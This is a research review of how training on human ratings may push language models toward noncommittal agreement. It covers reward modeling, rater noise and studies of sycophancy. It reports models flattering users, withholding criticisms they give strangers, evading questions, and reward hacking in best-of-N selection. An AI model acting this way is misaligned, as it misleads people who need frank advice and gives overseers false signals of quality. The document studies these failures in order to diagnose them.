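# Risk aversion and noncommittal agreement in language models trained on human ratings

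## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides that process into three parts: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model by example to answer questions; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF; and further reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers use RLHF for qualities that a program cannot check, mostly style and preferences that people find hard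 to put into words.

Human approval is a noisy training signal. Raters make mistakes, change their minds and differ in taste, and the reward model trained to predict their choices gets some of them wrong. This raises the question of whether optimizing for such a signal favors answers that few people dislike, especially noncommittal answers that seem to side with the user.

Suppose a user writes that a friend is opening a restaurant that is sure to survive its first two years, and asks whether investing all their savings in it is a good plan. A model could simply agree. It could warn the user frankly that many restaurants close early, that they would have no savings left if this one failed, and that a bad investment can end a friendship. Or it could reply that it is wonderful to believe in a friend, that backing someone's dream can be very meaningful, and that the user should take the step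 that feels right. This last reply sounds supportive, and no later event could prove it wrong. It is noncommittal agreement, which differs from sycophancy in the usual sense, where the model endorses the user's view outright because the user holds it.

### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Developers start with a model they have already fine-tuned on good examples. They have it write two answers to the same prompt, show both to a person and record which one the person prefers. They use many of these records to train a reward model that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce answers that score highly.

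Some developers collect ratings instead, such as a score from one to five for a single answer, or a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, comparisons are the common choice for training, and ratings mostly serve as extra information. Comparison forms often have grades ("much better", "slightly better"), but developers tend to reduce these to a win or loss before training. When several people have judged the same pair, developers also tend to keep only the majority's choice, so a two-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous vote in the training data.

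To turn wins and losses into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the frank warning has an invented score of 1 and the noncommittal reply has 0.6, the gap is 0.4, and the frank reply should win 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, of comparisons. A gap of 1 would mean 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

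The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Its training loss for one comparison is −ln P(winner beats loser). With the scores above, a rater who picks the frank reply adds a loss of −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and a rater who picks the noncommittal one adds −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss. If exactly 60% of raters pick the frank reply, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

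### From scores to a trained model

The last step treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for a given prompt. Developers look for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before this step. KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the new policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small β means strong optimization. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still opens with the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry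 loss.

As an example of this trade-off, suppose the frank and noncommittal replies are the only ones possible, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.2.

| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 50% frank, 50% noncommittal | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always frank | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 88% frank, 12% noncommittal | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

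The mixed policy in the bottom row is the best one available, and there is no need to search for it. For any set of scores, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

which means: take the old probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. In the example the multipliers are exp(1/0.2) = 148.4 and exp(0.6/0.2) = 20.1, and 148.4 is 88% of their sum. With β at 1 the frank reply would get only 60%. With β at 0.05 it would get more than 99.9%. A modest difference in score can thus become near-certainty in behaviour if the optimization is strong enough.

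Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from the same optimum in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but they define β inversely, so a large β means strong optimization. They note that the formula describes an ideal, which practical algorithms approach when they run close to convergence on a model flexible enough to represent it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. This method aims at the same optimum, so arguments about the objective apply to it too.

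### What the spread of a score can mean

So far each reply has had one fixed score, but now the scores vary. The frank reply still has a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 3, and the noncommittal reply still has a mean of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. These invented numbers were chosen to make the frank reply better on average but far less predictable. If zero means indifference and the scores follow a bell curve, the frank reply scores below zero about 37% of the time and the noncommittal reply about 2% of the time.

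What varies, though? There are at least three candidates, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

Rater noise is random variation in one person's judgement of the same answer. A rater who likes a frank warning about savings on Monday may find it preachy on Thursday. Rater disagreement is a stable difference between people, as when a cautious saver consistently values the warning and someone who built a business on a friend's money consistently resents it. Reward-model uncertainty is uncertainty about an answer's true score. The training data may contain few frank answers about savings, which makes the model's score for one less reliable.

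The remedies differ too. Asking more people, or asking the same people more often, averages out noise. It also measures disagreement more accurately but does not reduce it. More data of the right kind reduces the reward model's uncertainty, but not the disagreement between people.

Ordinary training data does not distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater. A 60% win rate for the frank reply gives a score gap of 0.405 whether six people in ten always prefer it and the other four never do, or everyone picks it six times in ten. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, including the rater's identity and passing errors. They proved that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their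 Borda count, the average probability of beating the other answers. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit.

### How steady raters are

The most direct way to measure rater noise is to have the same person judge the same pair of replies again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them came back three days later to judge some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first rated the reply "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

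If a rater has a settled favourite in every pair but picks it only with probability q, two sessions will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. The 68% agreement between sessions is therefore consistent with a rater who chooses against their own preference one time in five. With only ten raters, the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, even if the 75 comparisons were independent of each other. However, the researchers had screened the pairs for large differences in content, so the choices were not close.

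Ratings on a scale are also inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, for cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the prompt and reply were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave a plain greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

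In another of their cases, a chatbot gave a neutral answer when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same rater scored that answer 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind. If that is common, a standard deviation of 0.3 for a vague answer is too low. The greeting case also supports this, since few texts commit to less than "hello". But the 44 cases were selected because their scores were inconsistent. They prove that bland answers can get erratic scores, but they don't show whether bland answers get them more or less often than frank ones, which is the comparison that matters.

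Noise in human ratings may not cancel out when the ratings are averaged. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters into two halves by consistency. The less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so including them lowers the overall average.

### How far raters differ from each other

How often people agree depends heavily on the task. The highest recent figure is close to 80% of pairs, from *TaP* (2025), but its three raters should agree more than most groups because they were all doctoral students in computer science and native Chinese speakers.

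In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and 57.8% of the verdicts were unanimous. A majority vote decided the training labels for the rest. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. On a scale corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, law scored 0.50 and daily life 0.37.

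The lowest agreement figure comes from emotional conversations. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters agreed on the better reply 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair agreed only 49.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A question about a friend, a dream and one's savings is probably more like these conversations than like a report on tax law, but three people are weak evidence of how much raters disagree in general.

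In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that most disagreement between raters reflects individual preference rather than mistakes. They studied two datasets with several raters per pair of responses, and found disagreements that went beyond mild or tied verdicts in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted a sample of these pairs by likely cause. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, followed by causes such as formatting and prompts that allowed more than one reading. Factual errors or broken output played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

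That is plausible but not quite established, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters to judge again. Two people with identical tastes who each mistakenly pick the response they like less one time in five would agree only 68% of the time, and an observer would find a difference in length or format that seemed to explain nearly every split. Telling such mistakes from real disagreement requires repeated judgements from the same people, which few preference datasets contain.

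### How far reward models differ from each other

Reward models trained on the same human data can give the same answer different scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings and had each score the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman, and the scores varied widely. They attribute the variation to the randomness of training and to limited data (typically hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less data than a language model is trained on). In their analysis, they treat each score as the true reward plus an error drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width that differs from answer to answer.

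Some of that variation may be harmless. Bradley-Terry training determines only the gaps between scores, so two reward models can give the same answer very different scores and still agree on every comparison. Variation in the gaps, however, can mislead a policy. The Superman case also shows that reward-model uncertainty does not have to follow human controversy, since the answer is neither contested nor vague.

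The score also does not show whether raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested standard reward models on pairs that had split the raters, and the models favoured one answer by a similar margin to pairs where the raters had agreed. This was true even of models trained on every individual vote rather than only the majority's choice. A developer could not tell from the frank reply's score alone that a third of raters dislike it.

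### The argument in premises

The claim that RLHF breeds noncommittal agreement can now take a definite form.

1. Answers that commit to a contestable claim get more variable scores than answers that commit to nothing.
2. Training penalizes that variability, so a steady score can beat a higher but less certain one.
3. The answer with the steadiest score is usually one that sounds agreeable and stays vague.

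If all three hold, the user with the restaurant gets the warm, empty reply even though the frank one has the higher average score.

The first premise should be tested rather than assumed, especially given the erratic scores for a greeting and a neutral answer. The third contains two claims, because a vague reply can be discouraging as easily as encouraging, and we would still need to explain why training would favor the encouraging kind. A rival account does not depend on variance. If raters give supportive replies higher scores on average, ordinary reward maximization will produce more of them, and Shapira and colleagues explain the growth of sycophancy in a similar way.

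The second premise has the most immediate problem. The objective contains an average reward and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but no term for variability in reward. With mean rewards of 1 for the frank reply and 0.6 for the other, the optimal policy favours the frank reply at every β, provided the two start with equal probability. Any penalty on variability must therefore come from how developers handle uncertain scores, how comparisons combine divided opinions, or the reference policy itself.

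## What counts as noncommittal agreement

Noncommittal agreement is a reply that sounds supportive of the user but makes no claim about their question that could turn out wrong. Such replies usually contain some checkable statements, but these don't answer the question. For example, a model could tell a user who is deciding whether to invest their savings in a restaurant that restaurants depend on their location, which is true but doesn't help the user decide.

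A reply can fit this definition without being a fault. Someone who writes that they miss their late father probably wants sympathy rather than a judgement. Noncommittal agreement becomes a fault when the message calls for a judgement and the model has grounds to give one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for sycophancy as a whole, counting only inappropriate agreement, meaning validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Its grading scale has seven types of reply, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Noncommittal agreement would mostly fall under omission or implicit validation, the two types next to explicit validation.

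Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) divide the behaviour differently in *ELEPHANT*. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the image people want to have of themselves. They measure emotional validation separately from indirectness, meaning hedging or vague suggestions instead of clear statements. Noncommittal agreement is roughly the overlap between validation and indirectness.

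### Four tests

One way to detect noncommittal agreement is to keep the facts the same and reverse the user's opinion. If the investor is now reluctant instead of eager, and the model praises their prudence and tells them to trust their instincts, its support follows the user's opinion. Sometimes the model can give the same reply in both cases, since an eager investor and a reluctant one would each read "take the step that feels right" as encouragement. A fair reply may also stay the same, but it contains something that each of them would rather not hear.

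Cheng and colleagues ran a version of this reversal test on 11 models. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing cases where forum users had cleared the poster. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other party's side. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, they cleared both parties in 48% of pairs on average, with a range from 15% to 68%. In free replies, they were indirect with both parties in 41% of pairs and emotionally validated both in 60%. GPT-4o may have made some wrongdoers more sympathetic than in the original, which would make clearing both parties less inconsistent. The 48% figure concerns firm verdicts, so it measures flattery more than evasion. The 41% figure is a better measure of noncommittal agreement, though an indirect reply can also be unsympathetic.

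Another test is whether any later fact could show the reply to be wrong. A prediction that the restaurant will thrive is wrong if the restaurant closes, but no event could show that "take the step that feels right" was wrong. The test has to be slightly wider for advice such as "don't invest more than you can afford to lose", which isn't a prediction but still commits the model to a view. Someone could argue against that view by showing that the user has a secure income and little need of savings.

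A model that gives no judgement may not have one to withhold. To check, researchers can present the user's account as a stranger's and ask the model to evaluate it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is built on this comparison. If the model condemns the stranger's conduct but has only kind words for the user who did the same thing, it has withheld a judgement from the user.

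The last test is whether the user, after reading the reply, can state what the model advised or concluded, or at least that it gave no answer. This matters most for polite criticism, because users can miss even a firm objection when it is worded politely.

### Replies that look similar

The table applies the reversal and later-fact tests to six invented replies to the investor.

| Kind of reply | Example | If the user were reluctant instead | What could show it wrong |
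|---|---|---|---|
| Noncommittal agreement | Believing in a friend is wonderful. Take the step that feels right. | Just as encouraging | Nothing |
| Open flattery | You have great judgement, and this place will be a hit. | The verdict reverses | The restaurant closes |
| Calibrated uncertainty | I'd guess a 30% chance that it closes within two years. The accounts would tell us more. | Same estimate | Similar restaurants close far more or less often |
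| Fair balance | A stake could pay well, but you'd have no reserve and couldn't easily sell it. | Same points | The stake is easy to sell |
| Refusal | I can't advise on individual investments. | Same refusal | Nothing, but it doesn't pose as an answer |
| Tactful disagreement | I see why you want to help. I still wouldn't put in everything, because you'd have nothing left if it closed. | Same advice, different opening | The user has other money to live on |

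Calibrated uncertainty is especially easy to confuse with evasion, because neither gives a yes or no. But calibrated estimates can be checked against outcomes. If a model gives each of a hundred restaurants a 30% chance of closing and seventy close, its estimates are bad, though a single closure wouldn't show that. "Nobody can know how these things will go" can't be checked this way. A useful expression of doubt also identifies the missing information, such as a restaurant's accounts, so that the user can look for it.

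A refusal fails the later-fact test just as an empty reply does, but after a refusal users know they must look elsewhere. Refusing can also be the right response to missing evidence. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), one user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Claude Mythos Preview declined and explained that it had too little information.

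Tactful disagreement and noncommittal agreement may open with the same sentence, so a warm tone doesn't distinguish them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates engaging with a user's view from deferring to it. The distinction depends on whether the advice stays the same when the user's opinion changes.

### Hard cases

Some replies take no side because the evidence doesn't clearly favor one. Suppose a user writes that paying off a mortgage early always beats investing the money. A model answers that early repayment saves a known amount of interest, that shares may earn more but can fall for years, and that the choice depends on the mortgage rate and how well the user could bear a loss. This reply is fair because it disputes the user's "always" and makes points that can be checked, and a user with the opposite view would get the same points. But if the user had mentioned a mortgage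 rate of 12%, the same reply would look evasive, because the facts would strongly favor early repayment. The wording alone therefore isn't enough to judge whether a balanced reply is fair, since that depends on the evidence.

Political prompts raise a similar difficulty. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, treats hedging as reasonable when a prompt presents a political position neutrally, for instance by asking for the evidence on both sides. It treats hedging differently when the user asks for a persuasive essay defending one position. That task calls for commitment, even if the model has no opinion of its own.

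Caution is often correct when a model has heard only one side of a story. Anthropic's examples of sycophancy include a model that agrees a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's account. A cautious model can still say that a partner who denies things the user has in writing is behaving badly, while noting that it has heard only one side. The first part is a conditional claim that new facts could support or undermine. The reply "Your feelings are valid, and only you know your relationship" gives the user no such claim to examine.

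Questions are harder to classify because they can't be false. A question is noncommittal if no answer to it would change the advice. "How much would you have left if the restaurant closed?" is therefore not noncommittal, but "What does this friendship mean to you?" probably is.

For some messages, no test gives a clear answer. One user wrote that they still believed a former partner was their soulmate, and Gemini replied that this was a powerful feeling and that holding on to the belief was understandable. Cheng and colleagues classify the reply as sycophantic because it accepts a doubtful assumption. The reply fits the definition of noncommittal agreement, but the user didn't ask for a judgement, and it is hard to think of a fact that would settle who is a soulmate. Calling the reply a failure requires a view about what helps people after a breakup, and reasonable people differ on that.

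### Withheld judgements and emotional context

In one post from the study by Li and colleagues, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it, pushed the other jurors towards conviction and was pleased with the 18-year sentence. Asked to evaluate the juror, a model called the conduct highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the user sent the post as their own message, the model gently suggested that disclosure might have been better. When the model was also given a note that the user had been feeling sad, it said that the user had kept their cool and that feelings about the outcome were natural.

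Li and colleagues ran this comparison on seven models with 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and 400 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, a forum for opinions their writers expect others to reject. For the independent evaluation, they asked about each post in five wordings and took the majority judgement. For the user-facing reply, they sent the post alone, as if the user had written it. GPT-4.1 labelled the stance of each reply, and its labels agreed substantially with those of three human annotators on a sample of 140.

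On the conflict posts, every model withheld many of its own criticisms. Where the independent evaluation had found the narrator at fault, between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of user-facing replies left out that judgement. Shifts towards blame were rare. Llama's rate was 4%, but that is only one of the 25 posts where it had cleared the narrator. However, the labels have only two values, so a reply that defends the juror and one that changes the subject both count as finding no fault.

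The opinion posts are more informative here because their labels include "neither agree nor disagree". Llama softened by moving towards agreement, and fully endorsed 39.5% of the opinions it had partly criticized in the independent evaluation. GPT-5 more often softened by taking no stance. It did this on 23.5% of the opinions it had partly criticized and 17.6% of those it had rejected, together about 19% of all the posts.

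Some of that silence may be reasonable, because the user hasn't asked for comments. The independent prompt asks for comments on an opinion, while the user-facing prompt contains only the opinion, and someone who states an unpopular view isn't necessarily asking for an assessment of it.

The comparison between emotional states avoids this problem because the post stays the same and only a note about the user's recent mood is added. On the conflict posts, a note that the user had been lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points on average, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. Li and colleagues suggest that such moods signal vulnerability, but that can't be the whole explanation, since joy also raised the rate, by 7.8 points. Any mention of feelings seems to soften the replies, and unhappy feelings seem to soften them somewhat more.

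On the opinion posts, negative moods generally made models less likely to move from partial criticism to full agreement and more likely to take no stance. The largest effect was in GPT-4o. When the note described the user as angry, the share of its disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63.2 points. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 posts, so the rise amounts to about 24 posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also moved to no stance more often, with increases of 22 to 45 points across most moods for both partial criticism and disagreement. Claude barely changed on the opinion posts, but on the conflict posts it withheld 16 points more criticism when users themselves mentioned their distress in the conversation.

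Li and colleagues read a sample of the replies that took no stance and called the patterns evasive sycophancy. The most common was selective engagement, in which a model responds only to the least controversial part of a post. When a user accused political groups of hypocrisy and cited hostile comments online, models answered that online discussions can become heated. Gemini relied most on rephrasing, which restates the user's opinion and adds that the issue is complex. DeepSeek often displayed concern, assuring users that their feelings were real and valid. GPT-5 also asked open questions that redirected the conversation.

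Replies labeled "neither" aren't necessarily supportive, since the label also covers neutral information. But these no-stance replies scored highest on an automatic measure of empathy, and replies that agreed scored lowest. The emotions in the no-stance replies also matched the user's own emotions least well. "Warm, generic and without a position" fairly describes noncommittal agreement, and this is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring it.

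### Corrections that readers miss

A model can contradict a user and still leave them thinking they were right. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements drawn from exam questions, such as a wrong figure for how often sunspots increase, with 537 statements in each of five languages: English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms on the topic or a professor asked for papers, and mentioned the false statement only in passing.

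For the students and professors, 65.3% of replies contained some pushback. Models mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all replies, so about 45% of the replies that pushed back also affirmed the error in some way. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most, in 60.1% of its replies. The affirmation usually came first. Typically, fewer than half of the replies with pushback contained an explicit refutation; others used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Models also pushed back less when the user attributed the error to a textbook than to a friend.

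The researchers then tested how such replies affected readers' beliefs. They recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. The replies refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back indirectly, affirmed it and then pushed back indirectly, or only affirmed it. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made beliefs more accurate. After indirect pushback, they rated the false statements as inaccurate less than 29% of the time. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers did so only 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%.

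The Chinese results differed in that only affirmation followed by indirect pushback produced a significant correction. They don't support much of a conclusion about culture, because the Chinese speakers had more formal education than the other groups, and an even split across three languages and four conditions would put just 25 people in each cell. Some participants may also have missed the correction, since the replies averaged 46.7 lines, with pushback on two or three of them, and participants had to pick out search terms as they read.

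These replies fail the reader test, but they contain a checkable claim, so they are not noncommittal agreement in the strict sense. The distinction matters for training because a model that already disagrees needs to word its disagreement more clearly, while an evasive model needs to learn to take a position.

### Rates in everyday advice

Cheng and colleagues also compared models with people on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies and people in 21%. GPT-5 exceeded the human rate by 32 percentage points and GPT-4o by 78. The human replies were crowdsourced and may be blunter than good advice should be, so the gap doesn't measure how often models were wrong to be indirect. Still, models were often indirect even when the user had asked what to do.

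Anthropic's study has the advantage of using real conversations. From a sample of one million Claude chats in March and April 2026, its researchers identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 11% were about money and 12% were about relationships. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the 38,000 conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not.

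These figures are much lower than Cheng and colleagues', but they measure something else. Anthropic's classifier checked for willingness to push back, steadiness under challenge, proportionate praise and frankness. An evasive reply could score lower on frankness, but the classifier did not count evasion separately. Anthropic's examples are mostly confident endorsements, such as telling someone that quitting their job without a plan sounds like the right call. A model could therefore score well on this measure while becoming vaguer.

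*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash with earlier systems, including ChatGPT-3.5. It found that the later models agreed much less often and took neutral stances much more often. All of these models are now old, and a neutral stance on abortion or atheism may be appropriate. Still, a developer who tracks only agreement could mistake a shift to neutrality for an improvement in honesty.

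### Graders and the preference for "Maybe"

Most of these rates depend on AI graders, which may not recognize hedging reliably. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models by having them grade political replies for hedging and then challenging their verdicts. On a yes-or-no scale, repeating the request changed 0.1% of verdicts, expressing mild doubt changed 11.9%, and citing a made-up consensus of three reviewers changed 54%. About nine in ten of the changes under the made-up consensus were towards calling the reply hedged.

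No one argued with the graders in the studies above, so the relevant figure is the one for simple repetition. It suggests that graders are consistent, but it does not establish that they are accurate, because these political replies have no agreed correct labels and a grader can make the same mistake every time.

In another experiment, models leaned towards the noncommittal word even when there was nobody to please. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times for each of 200 items. When the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", the models preferred "Maybe", and some also favoured "No" in certain languages.

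This is weak evidence about evasion because it comes from one item and involved no user with an opinion to support. The same models had many arbitrary biases, and most favoured option C when all four options were blank. If "Maybe" came third in the list, its position might partly explain why the models chose it. The result still suggests that a noncommittal answer can be a model's default as well as a response to social pressure.

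### Behaviour and its cause

None of these comparisons can show that training on human ratings produced the behaviour. They test finished models, whose habits may come from the text they first learned from, in which people are often gentler when speaking to someone than when speaking about them. The habits may also come from the examples used in fine-tuning, or from a developer's decision to keep its model out of political arguments. Users often prefer affirming answers and reward models may favour vague ones, but even if either were established, it would still be unclear how much it contributed. A more direct test would repeat the stranger comparison on the same model before and after preference training, with several values of β.

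Two of the research teams trained models and compared the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning against an AI judge. When the judge's grading criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria downplayed them. The effect is modest, the team had chosen values likely to produce it, and the approval came from an AI rather than from people. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-8B directly on comparisons that favoured a clear reply wherever the human answer had been clear. On requests for advice, its rate of indirectness fell from 73 points above the human rate to 4 points below. This shows that training on comparisons can remove indirectness, but it doesn't prove that earlier training on comparisons caused it.

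Anthropic changed the training of its commercial models without a controlled comparison. Its researchers wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the kinds of pressure that had made Claude sycophantic, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. They then had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, but much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the drop. Its researchers suspect that Claude gives way under pressure because training made it helpful and empathetic. That would be an effect of rewarding warmth and would not require any aversion to uncertain scores.

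## How an optimizer treats an uncertain score

Noisy ratings can make a language model cautious only if some step of training penalizes answers whose scores vary. The standard objective has no such penalty, but developers also sample several answers, select among them or compare them, and sometimes correct the scores for uncertainty. Some of these steps take no account of how much a score varies, some favour answers with variable scores, and only a deliberate correction reliably penalizes them.

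### Averages ignore the spread

In the investor example, the frank reply's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while the noncommittal reply's has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If a new rater scores the reply each time the model produces one, the frank reply wins a single comparison only 55% of the time. But reinforcement learning makes many small updates, and errors in opposite directions cancel. After 100 scores for each reply, the frank one has the higher average 91% of the time, and after 1,000 it practically always does.

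The average reward of a policy π is the sum over answers of π(y) × μ(y), where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y and μ(y) is the mean score of that answer. Because only the means matter, the objective is risk-neutral, so a variable score counts the same as a steady one with the same mean.

Errors cancel like this only if they change from one score to the next. Developers usually freeze the reward model while they train the policy, so it repeats the same error every time it scores the same answer. If its error on the frank reply has a standard deviation of 3, about 45% of the reward models a developer might train would score the noncommittal reply higher. With β at 0.2, the policy would move strongly towards whichever reply its reward model scored higher. Averaged over many reward models, the frank reply would get a probability of about 55%, compared with 88% if the scores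 were exact.

Caution doesn't cause this loss for the frank reply. If the two means were swapped, the same errors would raise the frank reply from 12% to about 45%. Errors in a frozen reward model make the outcome more random without pushing it towards the steadier answer.

The reward model must also learn the right means. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average benefit if the noise has the same distribution for every answer and is not too unusual. The two replies to the investor don't meet that condition, because one score varies ten times as much as the other. Their ranking by Borda count may therefore differ from their ranking by mean.

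### Picking the best of several scores favours the spread

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The expected top score among N draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ + m × σ, where m grows with N. The value of m is about 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

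Selecting the highest-scoring reply is risk-seeking because it favors replies whose scores vary more. With four candidates of each kind, the best frank reply has an expected score of 1 + 1.03 × 3, or about 4.1, and the best noncommittal reply has an expected score of 0.6 + 1.03 × 0.3, or about 0.9. A frank reply has the highest score of all eight about 94% of the time. Even if the frank replies had a mean of zero, well below the noncommittal replies' mean of 0.6, one of them would still score highest about 85% of the time.

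Whether this is good depends on what causes the spread. If some frank replies really are much better than others, the winner's high score is accurate. If the spread is only scoring error, the winner's true value is still 1 on average, so its score is 3.1 points too high, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 and a short, correct solution to another problem 976th. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimization finds answers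 that score well because of the reward model's errors rather than the answers' quality.

Reinforcement learning can drift the same way without an explicit selection step, since a policy that happens on an overscored answer learns to repeat it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a policy to maximize the average score of five reward models. The variance among the five scores for the policy's answers almost tripled during training. In a second version, with a quarter of the training labels flipped to imitate human disagreement, it grew about 2.5-fold. Some of this growth may reflect the policy moving away from familiar text, regardless of how the unfamiliar text scored. Still, a policy that avoided uncertain scores would have reduced the variance.

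### What dividing by the spread does

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is now a common way to train a policy, and its formula contains a standard deviation that is easy to mistake for a penalty on variable scores. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a reward model scores them. Each score r then becomes an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The division changes how much weight each prompt gets. A group of bland replies with scores 0.3 apart produces advantages as large as a group of frank replies with scores 3 apart, even if the differences between the bland replies are pure noise. The division cannot change the order of answers within a group or single out an uncertain one, because every answer in the group has the same divisor.

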